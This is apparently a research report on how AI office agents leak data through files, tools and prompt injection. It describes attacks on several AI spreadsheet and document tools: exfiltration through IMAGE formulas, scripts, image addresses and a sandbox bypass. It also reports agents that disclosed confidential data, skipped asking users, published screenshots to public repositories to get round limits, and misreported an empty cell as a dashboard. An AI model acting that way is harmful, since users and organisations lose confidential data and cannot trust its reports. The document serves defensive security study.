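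Charts can expose whole data sets. An editable chart on a slide usually has an embedded workbook so that the user can change the figures. If the chart came from a larger workbook, that entire workbook may be embedded. The checklist in UK Government Security's *How to publish information safely quick guide* therefore includes a check for linked data in charts.

A teaching presentation from Odense University Hospital in Denmark contained patients' identification numbers in the data underlying one of its charts. GRC World Forums, a compliance news site, reports that the file had been on the website of the Region of Southern Denmark since May 2011 and contained the data of 3,915 patients. The region told the Danish regulator about it in March 2020. The region had regularly checked its website for social security numbers, but its scanning tool could not read the data underlying PowerPoint files.

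The regulator sought a fine of 500,000 kroner for the presentation and another 500,000 for a second breach. The district court imposed the full one million kroner, according to DKNyt's *Region får rekordbøde på en million for sjusk med data*, a Danish news report.

The Western High Court acquitted the region over the presentation in March 2026, according to Littler's *Missing security measures triggered GDPR fine* (2026), a law firm's summary. The court found that the region had taken organizational measures and that no technical tools could effectively identify the embedded data at the time. The region still had to pay 500,000 kroner for the second breach, a flaw in a database. The defense it used for the presentation may be harder to use today, because official guidance now warns about data behind charts.

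### Metadata

Office programs write much of a file's metadata automatically. The metadata Microsoft lists includes names, dates, email headers, details of the server where the file was stored and, for Word, the template name. An Excel workbook can also contain its own file location, a printer's network path and the passcode for a secure print job.

Some of this is trivial, but a folder path can include the code name of a planned takeover, and a template's name can identify another client. Pictures in the document also have their own metadata. The ICO mentions the coordinates where a photograph was taken and details of the device.

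Word marks text from the same editing session with a random number called a revision identifier, which it uses when merging two versions of a document. These identifiers contain no names or dates, but if two files share many of them, one was probably made from the other, or both from a common draft. This could expose a consultant who sold two competitors versions of the same report as custom work.

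Libraries that write Office files without running Office treat these fields differently. python-pptx, a widely used Python library for PowerPoint files, creates a new presentation by opening an empty PowerPoint file that comes with the library, as its *Working with Presentations* explains. The new presentation therefore starts with whatever metadata that file contains.

According to python-pptx's *Presentations*, the library doesn't set the author, dates or other core properties automatically, except in the rare case that a file has no core properties part. It doesn't increase the revision number when it saves, and a program has to update the "last modified by" field itself. The documentation doesn't discuss old metadata as a privacy problem, but it implies that if an agent opens an old deck, replaces the slides and saves the result, the new deck will keep the old author, editor and dates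 unless the agent's code changes them.

python-docx-oss, a variant of a popular library for Word files, puts its own name in the author field. python-docx-oss' *Core Document Properties* shows this in an example and explains that the company name is in a different part of the file. An agent could therefore correct the author and still leave another company's name in the document.

A library's name in the author field reveals only that code wrote the file, though some clients may care about that. A name inherited from an old file is worse because it can disclose someone's involvement in other work and attribute to them a document they have never seen.

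### What an agent is likely to leave in a file

The counts by Li and by Liu and colleagues cover ordinary files, and the leaks above came from people. How often an agent leaves the same things behind mostly has to be inferred from how it writes files.

Leftover source data is probably the biggest risk. Suppose a manager uploads a staff list and asks for a one-page summary. The easiest approach for the agent is to add a summary sheet to the workbook and save everything, which is how the PSNI employee began. The agent has a good reason to keep the list, because formulas in the summary stop working without it. It might also hide the list to make the workbook look tidy.

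Charts carry a similar risk, depending on how the agent builds them. An agent that gives the chart only the numbers it plots adds little to what the reader can already see. But if it copies a source workbook to build the chart, or reuses a chart from an older deck, it can embed every other sheet and column too. Inserting the chart as a picture avoids embedding the workbook, but then the user can't edit the figures, which people who ask for a PowerPoint file often want to do.

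Agents are also likely to write speaker notes, because most human presenters use them and an agent that has searched emails and reports for background will have material that doesn't fit on the slides. An agent could also put text outside the slide area by mistake, since an agent that builds slides with code places each text box by its coordinates and may never look at the finished slide.

Tracked changes, comments, hidden text, custom XML parts and cropped pictures are more likely to appear in a file that the agent edits than in one it writes from scratch. Pivot tables can appear in either, because an agent working inside Excel can create one with Excel's own command, and Excel then saves a copy of the data as it would for a person.

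Old formula results are less likely to remain in a workbook that an agent writes with openpyxl, because the library stores no results for formulas. But python-pptx keeps a presentation's old metadata unless the code changes it, and few users are likely to ask an agent to check the author field.

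## How have AI spreadsheet and document tools been made to leak data?

Since November 2025, security researchers have disclosed ways for an outsider to make an AI spreadsheet or document tool send its user's data to a server. These attacks are deliberate, unlike the accidental leaks by the PSNI and the hospitals. In most of them, the researchers used indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in a data set or an email that the tool read during an ordinary task.

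In three cases, the data leaked through something the AI tool had written into a spreadsheet or document. In the others, a file or email only triggered the leak, and the data left by another route, such as a script or a message. Checking files before release can reveal a suspicious formula in a workbook, but not a script that has already run and left nothing behind.

The table lists the disclosures by date. ReLeak is the discoverers' name for three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and CVE-2026-26144 is a flaw's number in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

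| Tool | Date | Did the user have to approve anything? | How the data left | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Excel | Documented 18 November 2025 | Yes, but the prompt did not show the formula | Formula in the workbook | Clearer warning by 24 November |
| Ramp's Sheets AI | Reported 19 February 2026 | No | Formula in the spreadsheet | Fixed 16 March |
| Excel with Copilot (CVE-2026-26144) | Published 10 March 2026 | No, according to Microsoft | Network traffic of an unspecified kind | Security update the same day |
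| Copilot Cowork | Public by 26 May 2026 | No, but the user had to open a message | Picture in the message | Still vulnerable when the researchers published |
| ChatGPT for Google Sheets | Published 27 May 2026 | No | Script | Removed the model's ability to write scripts |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (ReLeak) | Published 3 December 2026 | No | Saved document, web image or code | Fixed between 17 September and 15 November |

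### Formulas in Claude for Excel and Ramp's Sheets AI

PromptArmor tested Claude for Excel while the add-in was in private beta. PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes a user who builds a financial model in a new workbook, with confidential revenue, costs and projections. The user copies industry growth statistics from the internet into a second sheet for comparison. The copied material includes instructions hidden in text the same color as the background, which Claude reads with the rest of the sheet.

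When the user asked for a summary and a visualization, Claude inserted an IMAGE formula whose address pointed to the researchers' server and contained a summary of the confidential financial model. Excel immediately requested the image, and the server's log recorded revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins. Claude told the user that it had added a professional financial dashboard, though the cell looked empty.

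Claude had first asked for permission to set a range of cells. The approval prompt was labeled "Add visualization" and didn't show the formula, so the user approved the edit without seeing the part that would send the data. Excel's own warning about external content didn't appear either.

In some runs, Claude also removed the evidence by accident. It checked the cell before the picture had loaded, treated the blank cell as an error and replaced the formula with an ordinary chart. Excel had already made the request by then, and anyone who reviewed the workbook later would have seen only a normal chart. Even in the runs where the formula stayed in place, cleaning the workbook before sending it to a client would have been too late, because the data left while the user was working on the file.

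After learning of the problem, Anthropic changed the approval prompt in Claude for Excel to warn users about formulas that can contact an outside server and show them the full formula. When PromptArmor tested the public beta on 24 November, the warning did not always appear. Anthropic had also made the newer Claude Opus 4.5 the default model, which PromptArmor found much harder to manipulate, though not immune. Users could still choose the older Sonnet 4.5, and the attack still worked on that model. The public beta also added file and image uploads to the chat, and these could also contain hidden instructions.

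Three months later, PromptArmor found nearly the same problem in Sheets AI, a spreadsheet agent from the financial software company Ramp. *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* uses the same set-up, with a confidential financial model and an imported table of industry statistics. The agent could edit a spreadsheet without asking for approval. Asked only to compare the two data sets, it inserted a formula that sent figures from the financial model to the researchers' server.

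PromptArmor reported this to Ramp on 19 February 2026 and wrote again on 27 February and 13 March. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March, 23 days after the first report, explaining that the report had arrived while the company was moving between disclosure programs. Two days later, Ramp said the problem was fixed. A company's procedure for reading such reports can therefore delay a fix more than the difficulty of the repair does. PromptArmor gives no details of what Ramp changed and reports no retest, so the only evidence for the fix is Ramp's statement.

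### Documents that Copilot saved

The most recent of these attacks are three "zero-click" attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. All three start with an email that contains hidden instructions. Cato AI Labs, the research team of the network security company Cato Networks, published them on 3 December 2026 in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026).

When the user later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material and follows the instructions in it. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), a news article in Portuguese, reports that the victim does not have to open the email, click anything or approve any permissions. The attack can fairly be called "zero-click", although it depends on the user asking Copilot a question.

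*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one of the three attacks, the researchers got Copilot to save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with confidential data in it. The data left the organization when Microsoft's background processing later accessed the file.

Of all the disclosures, this one comes closest to a finished document that leaks by itself. Microsoft's own systems triggered the leak without anyone having to open the document, much as with the Gotenberg PDF conversions. A reviewer who noticed the link might have thought it safe, because an ordinary hyperlink does nothing until someone clicks it. Stricter Office settings on employees' laptops would probably not have helped, because the laptops did not make the request.

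Microsoft claims, in Kulkarni's 2025 post, that its Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents build files in a way that keeps out external links. Faisal's finding means that customers can't assume every file from Copilot is free of harmful links, but it doesn't disprove Microsoft's claim, because Faisal doesn't identify which part of Copilot wrote the documents.

Cato reported its three findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the saved-document flaw on 11 November, roughly three months after the report. It made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which relies on reporting by the technology news site BleepingComputer, gives the same patch dates.

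### Scripts, messages and web requests

The other two ReLeak attacks needed no Office file. In one, Copilot put confidential information in the address of an image. When the user's browser loaded the image, Microsoft's Bing service fetched it and passed the information to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed this on 15 November.

The other attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python in a sandbox that should have no network access. The researchers bypassed that restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw Critical, scored its severity 8.6 out of 10, and fixed it first, on 17 September. AIAIAI.FYI points out that Microsoft had documented the network block that failed.

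Cato's researchers had disclosed an earlier Copilot attack, EchoLeak, in June 2025, while they worked for Aim Security, which Cato bought that September. Aim had reported the attack to Microsoft that January, and Microsoft had fixed it by the time of the disclosure. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Faisal quotes the researchers' opinion in December 2026 that "too little progress has been made." Microsoft also fixed all three ReLeak routes, but its general defenses against injected instructions had blocked none of the ReLeak attacks. Copilot had also gained new abilities since EchoLeak that created more ways for data to leak.

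PromptArmor's attack on ChatGPT for Google Sheets took far more data than the formula attacks. The add-on had more than 185,000 downloads within a month of its launch. *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes the demonstration, in which a user imported a data set with hidden instructions and asked ChatGPT to help integrate it into an internal financial model. ChatGPT then ran a script that the researchers controlled, using the permissions the user had given the add-on.

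The script sent the financial model to the researchers' server. That file linked to a budgeting spreadsheet, so the script copied that too, and it continued from one workbook to the next until it had taken 12. The attack on Claude for Excel took a summary because a formula can send only what fits in a web address. The script could take whole workbooks, including ones the user had not mentioned to ChatGPT.

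PromptArmor turned off the add-on setting that lets ChatGPT apply edits automatically, and the script still ran without an approval prompt. Clicking the stop button in the side panel did not halt a script that had already started. The same method could cover the side panel with an imitation of ChatGPT or open a pop-up requesting login details. After the original theft, an imitation panel could keep collecting whatever the user typed.

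PromptArmor told OpenAI about the problem on 8 May 2026 and received an automated reply. It wrote again on 12 and 18 May, heard nothing more and published on 27 May. It also criticized OpenAI's documentation for not telling users that the model could run scripts with their permissions. OpenAI then removed the model's ability to write scripts, which was more thorough than adding a warning because it didn't rely on users to make the right decision.

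Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft 365 agent, leaked files through messages. It works with its user's permissions, so it can read what the user can read. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* traces the problem to the automatic approval of emails and Teams messages. Willison (2026) explains that the agent could send an email to the user's own inbox without asking. The email could include an image from an outside server, and opening the email triggered a request for the image.

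A picture in an email to oneself can contact a server outside the trust boundary, even though the message never leaves the mailbox. That request could carry download links for files in the user's OneDrive, which anyone who received them could open without logging in. PromptArmor demonstrated the theft of financial data and personal information this way, and described Cowork as still vulnerable at the time of publication.

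The Excel flaw of March 2026 is the least documented of the cases. Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26144* (2026) classes it as cross-site scripting, in which a program puts outside input into a web page without making any code in it harmless. According to the advisory, an attacker could use the flaw to make Copilot's Agent mode in Excel send data out over the network without any action by the user. *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the attacker hides a script in an Excel file that runs when software processes the file.

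Microsoft credits an anonymous finder and describes no demonstration, so there is no record of what data left in testing. Microsoft also doesn't explain whether the request came from something in the workbook or from Copilot itself. The malicious file triggered the flaw, but the advisory contains no evidence that the data left through the file. Viewing the file in the preview pane could not trigger the flaw. Unlike the ReLeak fixes, this one required customers to install an update, which covered Microsoft 365 Apps for Enterprise.

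Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 on the standard scale, assuming that the attack needs no action from the victim and causes a high loss of confidentiality. But the vulnerability record at GCVE (2026) also includes a score of 4.7 from the US National Vulnerability Database, which assumed that the victim has to do something and that less data is exposed. There is no public description of the attack, so outsiders can't tell which assumptions are right. A company deciding how quickly to patch would be sensible to use Microsoft's score, since Microsoft knows how its product works.

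### Private data, untrusted material and a way out

Willison, who had warned about formulas in CSV files in 2017, calls the pattern behind these attacks the "lethal trifecta". A tool is at risk if it has access to private data, reads material that an attacker could have written, and can send data somewhere the attacker can see. The demonstrations with hidden instructions all combined these three conditions. With Claude for Excel, the financial model was the private data, the copied statistics were the material an attacker could have written, and the IMAGE formula could send the data out. With ReLeak, the equivalents were the user's work data, an email from a stranger, and a saved document, an image or a piece of code.

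All three are ordinary in office work. Analysts often compare a company's results with industry figures, which normally come from outside the company. The IMAGE function exists to show pictures. The user in PromptArmor's test did nothing that a manager would object to, so this kind of leak is hard to prevent with staff training alone.

Willison argues in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that the only reliable defense is to remove one of the three. Removing the private data would defeat the purpose of the tool. For Claude for Excel, PromptArmor advises companies to turn off web search and to keep outside content out of workbooks that contain sensitive data. An analyst could put the industry figures in a separate workbook, though this is less convenient. Copilot users can't keep outside content out of their email, because an inbox has to accept messages from strangers.

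Of the three, Willison considers the route for sending data out the easiest to remove. OpenAI removed it for ChatGPT's scripts. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped Claude from using a web-reading tool to follow links inside pages it had fetched, after Ayush Paul had used the tool to extract a user's name, home city and employer. In Claude for Excel, however, Anthropic kept the formulas and added a warning, so data can still get out and the user has to decide whether each formula is safe.

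Limiting where a tool can send data is a compromise, and it has failed several times. Willison's notes describe attacks on Salesforce's agent, the email program Superhuman and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. All three had such limits, but in each case the researchers found a permitted destination they could use to record data. When Superhuman was asked to summarize recent mail, the attack sent out the contents of dozens of emails, including financial, legal and medical information. Salesforce and Superhuman fixed the problems.

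Better models can also help defend against these attacks, as PromptArmor's results with Opus 4.5 show. But in May 2026 PromptArmor reported that an attack on Copilot Cowork had a high success rate against leading models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.7. The results suggest that a model's resistance in one product is a poor guide to its resistance in another. They don't show that the newer model was weaker, because the two attacks used different products and instructions.

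Willison would not rely on better models anyway. In his view, a security defense that works 99% of the time is a failure, because an attacker will look for the other 1%. *The Economist* had argued that builders of AI systems should accept some unreliability and add redundancy, as Victorian engineers did when they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. That comparison works better for random mistakes than for attacks, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of inboxes and needs it to work in only a few.

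### Demonstrations without known victims

None of these disclosures reports a real attack on a customer. PromptArmor's spreadsheet reports describe its own tests. Cato knew of no exploitation of the ReLeak flaws. Microsoft said in March that nobody had exploited the Excel flaw and that exploitation was unlikely, and the next day the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation.

GCVE's record also includes an EPSS score, which is a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. On 29 October 2026, the Excel flaw's score was about 1.3%, which is low but higher than the scores of about 70% of the vulnerabilities EPSS covers.

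The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there have been none. In the formula attacks, the request looks like an ordinary image request, and the clearest record of its contents is on the attacker's server. Claude sometimes overwrote the formula, which would have left the victim with nothing to find. Microsoft is better placed to look for past attacks on Copilot because Copilot runs on its servers, but customers have little chance of doing so on their own.

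PromptArmor and Cato, which found these leaks, both have a commercial reason to publish alarming results and to choose well-known targets. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors the AI features in its customers' suppliers, and its report on Ramp ends with an advertisement for that service. Cato sells products that protect AI agents. This incentive doesn't make the results false, and the affected vendors' responses support several of them. Anthropic changed its approval prompt, Ramp reported a fix, OpenAI removed a capability and Microsoft patched the ReLeak flaws.

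The vendors' responses confirm that the leaks were possible, but not that they were easy to cause. PromptArmor published no success rates for its three spreadsheet attacks, so it's unclear whether the hidden instructions worked nearly every time or only rarely. PromptArmor also wrote the instructions and chose what the user would ask. In the Claude for Excel test, it designed the instructions to take effect when the user asked for a visualization, so a user who wanted only a written summary might have been safe.

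The disclosures also don't show which product is safest, because researchers publish the attacks that work and rarely mention the tools that resisted them. Microsoft's products account for three of the six rows in the table, but Copilot is an attractive target for researchers because so many companies use it and it can read email, chats and files. A spreadsheet agent with no published attacks may be well designed, or researchers may not have looked at it.

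## Do agents put confidential data in files when nobody attacks them?

AI agents often disclose confidential data while doing ordinary office work, at least in simulations. Cyberhaven, which sells data security software, gave agents a routine marketing task, and they made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026).

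The agents had to prepare and publish a report on six months of a product's performance. They could read a simulated company's internal documents, which included the material they needed as well as customer data and board papers. The sensitive documents were identifiable as confidential, and the researchers observed that agents often recognized this during the task but disclosed the information anyway.

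Cyberhaven tested five models. 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists them as DeepSeek, Kimi K3, Qwen, Claude and GPT-6.1. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, disclosed confidential information in 57 of their 60 runs. The other 30 disclosures came from the 40 runs of Claude and GPT-6.1, a lower rate but still far too high for an agent that publishes without supervision.

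In 16 of the 60 runs with open-weight models, the models made entire confidential files public. In their other 41 disclosures, they revealed information taken from the files. A company that only blocks confidential files from leaving would miss such information once an agent has put it in a new report.

The two news reports differ on what the agents were told. 商傳媒 writes that the prompts explicitly required confidentiality, while Business Quarter mentions only that the documents were identified as confidential. If 商傳媒 is right, the agents disobeyed an instruction. Otherwise, they failed to keep confidential board papers out of a public report, which most employees would do without being told.

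### Agents that didn't ask

An agent that is unsure about a figure can ask its user, but in 69 of the 87 disclosures the agent never raised the confidential material. In 54 cases, it published before the user had replied.

When agents asked for authorization, Cyberhaven's simulated user told them to use their own judgment. A real manager might have refused, so the experiment probably overstates the risk somewhat. But the agent had mentioned the confidential material beforehand in only 18 of the disclosures, so a stricter manager could have refused only in those cases.

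Software classified the results, and people reviewed 29 of the runs. They found no false alarms, since confidential information had become public in all 29, and they agreed with the software's classification in 26. It's less clear how much harm the disclosures would have done, because one customer's name and a complete board paper both count as disclosures.

The 87% figure comes from one simulated company and one publishing task, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents leak data in real businesses. Cyberhaven's agents could publish their work themselves, whereas most tools that write Word, Excel and PowerPoint files deliver them to a user, who can read them before anyone else does. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what an agent may put in a draft than of how often the draft will reach an outsider.

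Cyberhaven also has a commercial interest in showing that agents leak data. It left its own security product for agents out of the experiment, so the results don't show that the product would have helped.

### The right information for the wrong reader

Much of the earlier research on leaks from agents dealt with attacks, according to *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). The Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, where the researchers work, jointly tested agents in realistic scenarios with harmless requests. Withholding all sensitive data from an agent would often make it useless. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) explains that agents frequently need personal or confidential data to work effectively, and gives customer service and personnel work as common uses.

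The agent therefore has to decide what to pass on according to who will read it. A customer's late payments may belong in a report to the finance director, but not in a presentation to another customer. Privacy researchers call this contextual integrity, the idea that sharing information is appropriate if it fits the expectations of the setting it came from.

Fu and colleagues tested this with CI-Work, a set of 125 simulated workplace tasks. LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, reports that the tasks covered communication with bosses, staff, close colleagues, other teams and people outside the company. In each task, the agent had to find useful information and leave out inappropriate material on a similar subject, such as a remark in the same chat thread or email chain. Leading models broke the privacy expectations at rates of 16% to 51%.

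The agents leaked more when users asked them to be "thorough" or pointed them to specific sources, LeadDev reports. People who want a good report are likely to do both. For example, a user who asks for a thorough client presentation and mentions last month's project emails may make it more likely that an internal comment ends up on a slide.

An agent can avoid leaks by refusing to work, so a fair test also has to measure whether it does the job. AgentCIBench, from UKP Lab at the Technical University of Darmstadt, measures both by including in each task some items that the agent must share and others that it must not. Among agents that scored above 75% for usefulness, leakage ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 leaked comparatively little, mainly because it refused 41.9% of the time.

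In UKP Lab's results, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was both useful and fairly careful. Fu's statement to LeadDev that even state-of-the-art models can't balance privacy and usefulness therefore looks slightly too pessimistic, but Opus 4.7's leakage rate of 14% would still be hard to accept in work for clients. Being careful in ordinary tasks also doesn't protect a model from attack. PromptArmor manipulated several models in Copilot Cowork, including Opus 4.7.

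The newer models in Cyberhaven's experiment still disclosed confidential information in most runs. The studies' tasks differ too much to show whether models are improving. Neither CI-Work nor AgentCIBench is specifically about Office files, but an agent has to make the same decision about what to include when it writes a Word report.

### Screenshots that agents made public

In *PixelLeak*, published on 29 September 2026, the security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images on public pages of GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. The images came from developers at more than 300 organizations, including one of the world's largest technology companies and a leading AI lab.

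In the cases Glow investigated, a developer had asked an agent to show that a visual change to some software worked. The reviewers needed pictures from before and after the change. GitHub lets people attach pictures to a review in a web browser, but the agents worked through text commands and couldn't use that feature. Instead, they put the pictures in a public repository, a project folder that anyone can open, so the reviewers could see them.

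At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a repair to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records. The manufacturer's security team hadn't noticed, and the images were still online when Glow contacted the company.

Glow reproduced the behavior with a harmless Minesweeper game and an agent running Claude Opus 5. The agent noted in its recorded reasoning that the project was private and that pictures stored there would not display for reviewers. It concluded that it could only meet its requirements by storing them elsewhere, so it created a public repository. The agent doesn't mention in the reasoning Glow published that strangers could also see the pictures.

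A workaround like this can become standard practice. At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as reusable instructions for every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

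Glow sells security software for AI on employees' computers. Its figures don't show how often agents make this mistake, because nobody counted the agents that met the same obstacle and kept the pictures private. People also share some of the blame, since developers at about a third of the affected organizations were running a small open-source tool made for publishing screenshots, although Glow found that at several large organizations the agent had discovered the tool by itself. Many of the 13,000 images may have been harmless.

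These images were on web pages, but agents also put screenshots in slide decks and manuals. Glow warns companies not to rely on scanners alone to find exposed images, because scanners read text, not pixels. A person can easily read a customer's account number in a screenshot on a slide, but a search of the slide's text won't find it.

Agents can also copy sensitive text out of images. *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents copy such text from screenshots and documents into notes, messages and other outputs. The researchers assembled 500 images, including chats, forms and dashboards, and tested four commercial systems on 100 of them. They describe the failure as reproducible. If an agent copied an account number from a screenshot into a paragraph of an Office file, cropping or deleting the screenshot would not remove the number from the file.

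### Why cleaning leaves visible data in place

Suppose an agent writes a product report for publication and includes a confidential profit margin from a board paper. The margin appears in the third paragraph in the same font as the surrounding text, and the file stores it in the same part as that text.

Cleaning software can find comments, hidden sheets, metadata and external references because the file format marks them as such, but the format doesn't distinguish a confidential profit margin from one the company announced last week. The cleaned report may have no author's name or links and make no outbound requests, but every reader can still see the confidential margin.

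The staff who approved the PSNI workbook missed a list that was off the screen. Here, anyone who reads the product report will see the margin, but a reviewer may not know that it is confidential. They may never have opened the board paper, and the report may not name its source. To a reviewer who works in marketing, the margin may look like a useful statistic.

Searching for known secrets helps only if the agent copied them exactly. An agent may round a figure, turn it into a percentage or describe it in words. "Margins fell by about a third" discloses much the same information as the two margin figures it summarizes. Such changes also make it harder for data loss prevention (DLP) software to find sensitive data and block it from leaving, because a reworded sentence may have neither the pattern nor the label that the software looks for.

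The same fact can be both visible and hidden in one file. An agent that puts a profit margin on a slide may also include it in the workbook behind a chart, in the speaker notes or in a picture's description. Somebody has to check both the slide and the hidden content, because deleting the fact from one leaves it in the other.

The agents that Cyberhaven and Glow studied disclosed data openly, but researchers have also tested whether models can hide information in their own output.

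Visible disclosures are easiest to prevent before the agent starts writing. Business Quarter distinguishes permission to read company information from permission to distribute it. An agent may need financial records for an internal analysis but have no reason to publish them. For a client presentation, the user could give the agent a folder of files the client is allowed to see, instead of access to the whole mailbox. The agent then can't quote a confidential board paper, because it hasn't read it. However, choosing the files takes time, and the agent may miss something useful.

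## Do Office programs and approval prompts stop these leaks?

Microsoft designed Office's main protections for files that arrive from outside, such as downloads and email attachments. AI agents often write files on the user's computer or save them in the company's storage, where Office is less likely to treat them as suspicious. Approval prompts partly fill this gap by letting the user check an edit before the agent makes it. Both protections deal with requests and actions, so neither will remove a forgotten staff list or a confidential profit margin from a file.

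### What Office does with a downloaded file

When someone downloads a workbook from a website, Windows attaches a label called the Mark of the Web, which records where the file came from. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Windows sorts sources into five zones, from the user's own computer to restricted sites. By default, it marks only files from the internet and restricted sites.

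Excel then opens the workbook in Protected View, a read-only mode that turns off most editing functions. Microsoft's *What is Protected View?* lists other files that open this way, including attachments from senders the company considers unsafe and files in somebody else's OneDrive. Clicking "Enable Editing" ends Protected View and makes the file a trusted document. A user can also choose to trust everything a particular person shares from OneDrive, and later files from that person open normally.

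CSV files get less protection, even though they can contain formulas. Excel opens a CSV file from an untrusted location in Protected View only if the user or an administrator has turned on a setting for this.

Office runs any macros in the workbook if the file is in a trusted location, which is a folder that the user or administrator has exempted from checks, or if a trusted publisher has signed them. Otherwise it follows the administrator's policy or, if there is none, runs the macros only if the user enabled them in the past. The banner that reports a blocked macro has no button to enable it, but the user can still remove the mark in the file's properties. This default applies only to Office on Windows.

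Excel has separate external content settings for data connections, automatic updates of workbook links, and linked data types. By default, each setting prompts the user. The linked data types setting also covers pictures from the IMAGE function. If it blocks a picture, the cell shows a #BLOCKED! error.

If a user trusts a workbook, Microsoft recommends moving it to a trusted location instead of loosening the settings for every workbook. That is sensible for a single file, but anything an agent later saves in the same folder will skip the checks too.

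### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's recent changes mainly restrict old technology. Its *New Trust Center settings to block insecure file open protocols* (2025) announced that Office's Windows apps would by default stop opening files through outdated protocols for communicating with a server.

Microsoft also planned to stop Excel from refreshing links to workbooks in file types it already blocks. The change was due in late 2025, but Microsoft put it on hold on 25 November. One of its help pages still gives October 2025 as the start date, so an administrator who reads only that page might think the protection is on.

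Companies can turn on this restriction themselves. *Security Baseline for M365 Apps for enterprise v2512* (Munck, 2026) includes it in the settings Microsoft recommends to large organizations. The other new settings block two old chart components, active embedded objects in PowerPoint, and unencrypted connections when opening documents.

Microsoft began introducing Baseline Security Mode, a page of recommended settings for administrators, in November 2025. Microsoft's *Baseline security mode settings* describes options to block ActiveX controls, keep Excel from starting other programs through Dynamic Data Exchange, and open old file formats in Protected View.

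None of these new settings restricts formulas that contact a web server, such as IMAGE.

Microsoft's *Manage active content in Office documents* describes a more useful change. Previously, active content in a document the user had trusted could run even when an administrator's policy blocked it, but the policy now takes precedence.

### Why an agent's file may escape suspicion

Whether an agent's file gets the mark depends on how it reaches the user. A workbook that the user downloads from a chat website normally has it. Microsoft's own agents save their files to the user's OneDrive, and Microsoft says files have no mark if OneDrive's sync program downloads them or the user opens them from the website with "Open in Desktop App". An add-in edits a workbook that is already open, so there is no new file for Windows to mark. Pasting industry statistics from a website into a workbook doesn't create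 a new file either.

In PromptArmor's test of Claude for Excel, Excel's warning about external content did not appear for a workbook the researchers had created locally. PromptArmor lists four other situations in which the warning seems not to appear. All four follow from an earlier decision to trust the file, its folder, or linked data types, either for the session or permanently. The local workbook is more worrying because the user hasn't made any such decision. Microsoft's documentation describes a default warning whenever a user creates a linked data type and mentions no exception for local workbooks, so an administrator who read it would expect a prompt that PromptArmor didn't see.

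PromptArmor argues that protections from the macro era don't apply to AI tools, because the dangerous content is only text in a cell. This is true of the injected instructions, but Excel can recognize the formula that the agent then writes, and a strict setting can still block the picture the formula requests.

The client who receives the workbook by email may be better protected than the person who made it, since Windows marks email attachments. But Microsoft advises users to leave Protected View only for files from a trustworthy source, and a regular supplier would seem to be one. If the agent wrote the workbook with openpyxl, the client may also want to leave Protected View because the totals may look empty or wrong until Excel can calculate them.

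### Google Sheets and LibreOffice

Google Sheets checks the formulas regardless of where the file came from. Its warning banner appears when someone first adds or edits an import or IMAGE formula, and Sheets blocks these formulas until an editor clicks "Allow access". This applies even to a spreadsheet the user just created, so Sheets doesn't have the gap that PromptArmor found in Excel.

However, the permission covers the whole spreadsheet. Google shows the warning once per spreadsheet, and after one editor responds, other collaborators don't see it. Someone who allows access for a product photo therefore also allows it for formulas that an agent adds a month later. To withdraw permission, the user has to restore a version from before the warning and then remove the formulas.

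Some users also find the banner hard to understand. One user of Tiller's spreadsheets couldn't find the formulas that triggered it and eventually worked out that they were IMAGE formulas, according to the forum post *Some formulas are trying to send and receive data from external parties*. In another post, *Unresolvable error message*, a user wanted to refuse but saw only "Learn more" and "Allow access", and described the explanation as "above my pay grade". These are just two people, but both were trying to decide carefully and the banner didn't give them the information they needed.

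LibreOffice's *Security Options and Warnings* describes an option to block links from documents stored outside trusted locations, which leaves an empty frame in place of a linked picture. Unlike the Mark of the Web, this option covers a file that an agent has just saved in an ordinary local folder. But it is off by default, so it helps only people who know to turn it on.

According to its change log, LibreOffice 26.2.5, released in mid-2026, extends the program's control of link updates to media files, slideshow links and external data in spreadsheets. It also adds a notice about remote pictures in spreadsheets. Such notices can annoy people who use links every day. In the forum thread *Automatic update of external links has been disabled...Still*, a user complains of seeing one in LibreOffice 6, 7, 24 and 25, even for a file in a trusted location.

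### What Claude for Excel asks users to approve

An approval prompt doesn't depend on where the file came from, so it can work in a blank local workbook. As of June 2026, Anthropic stated that a confirmation would appear for seven classes of function:

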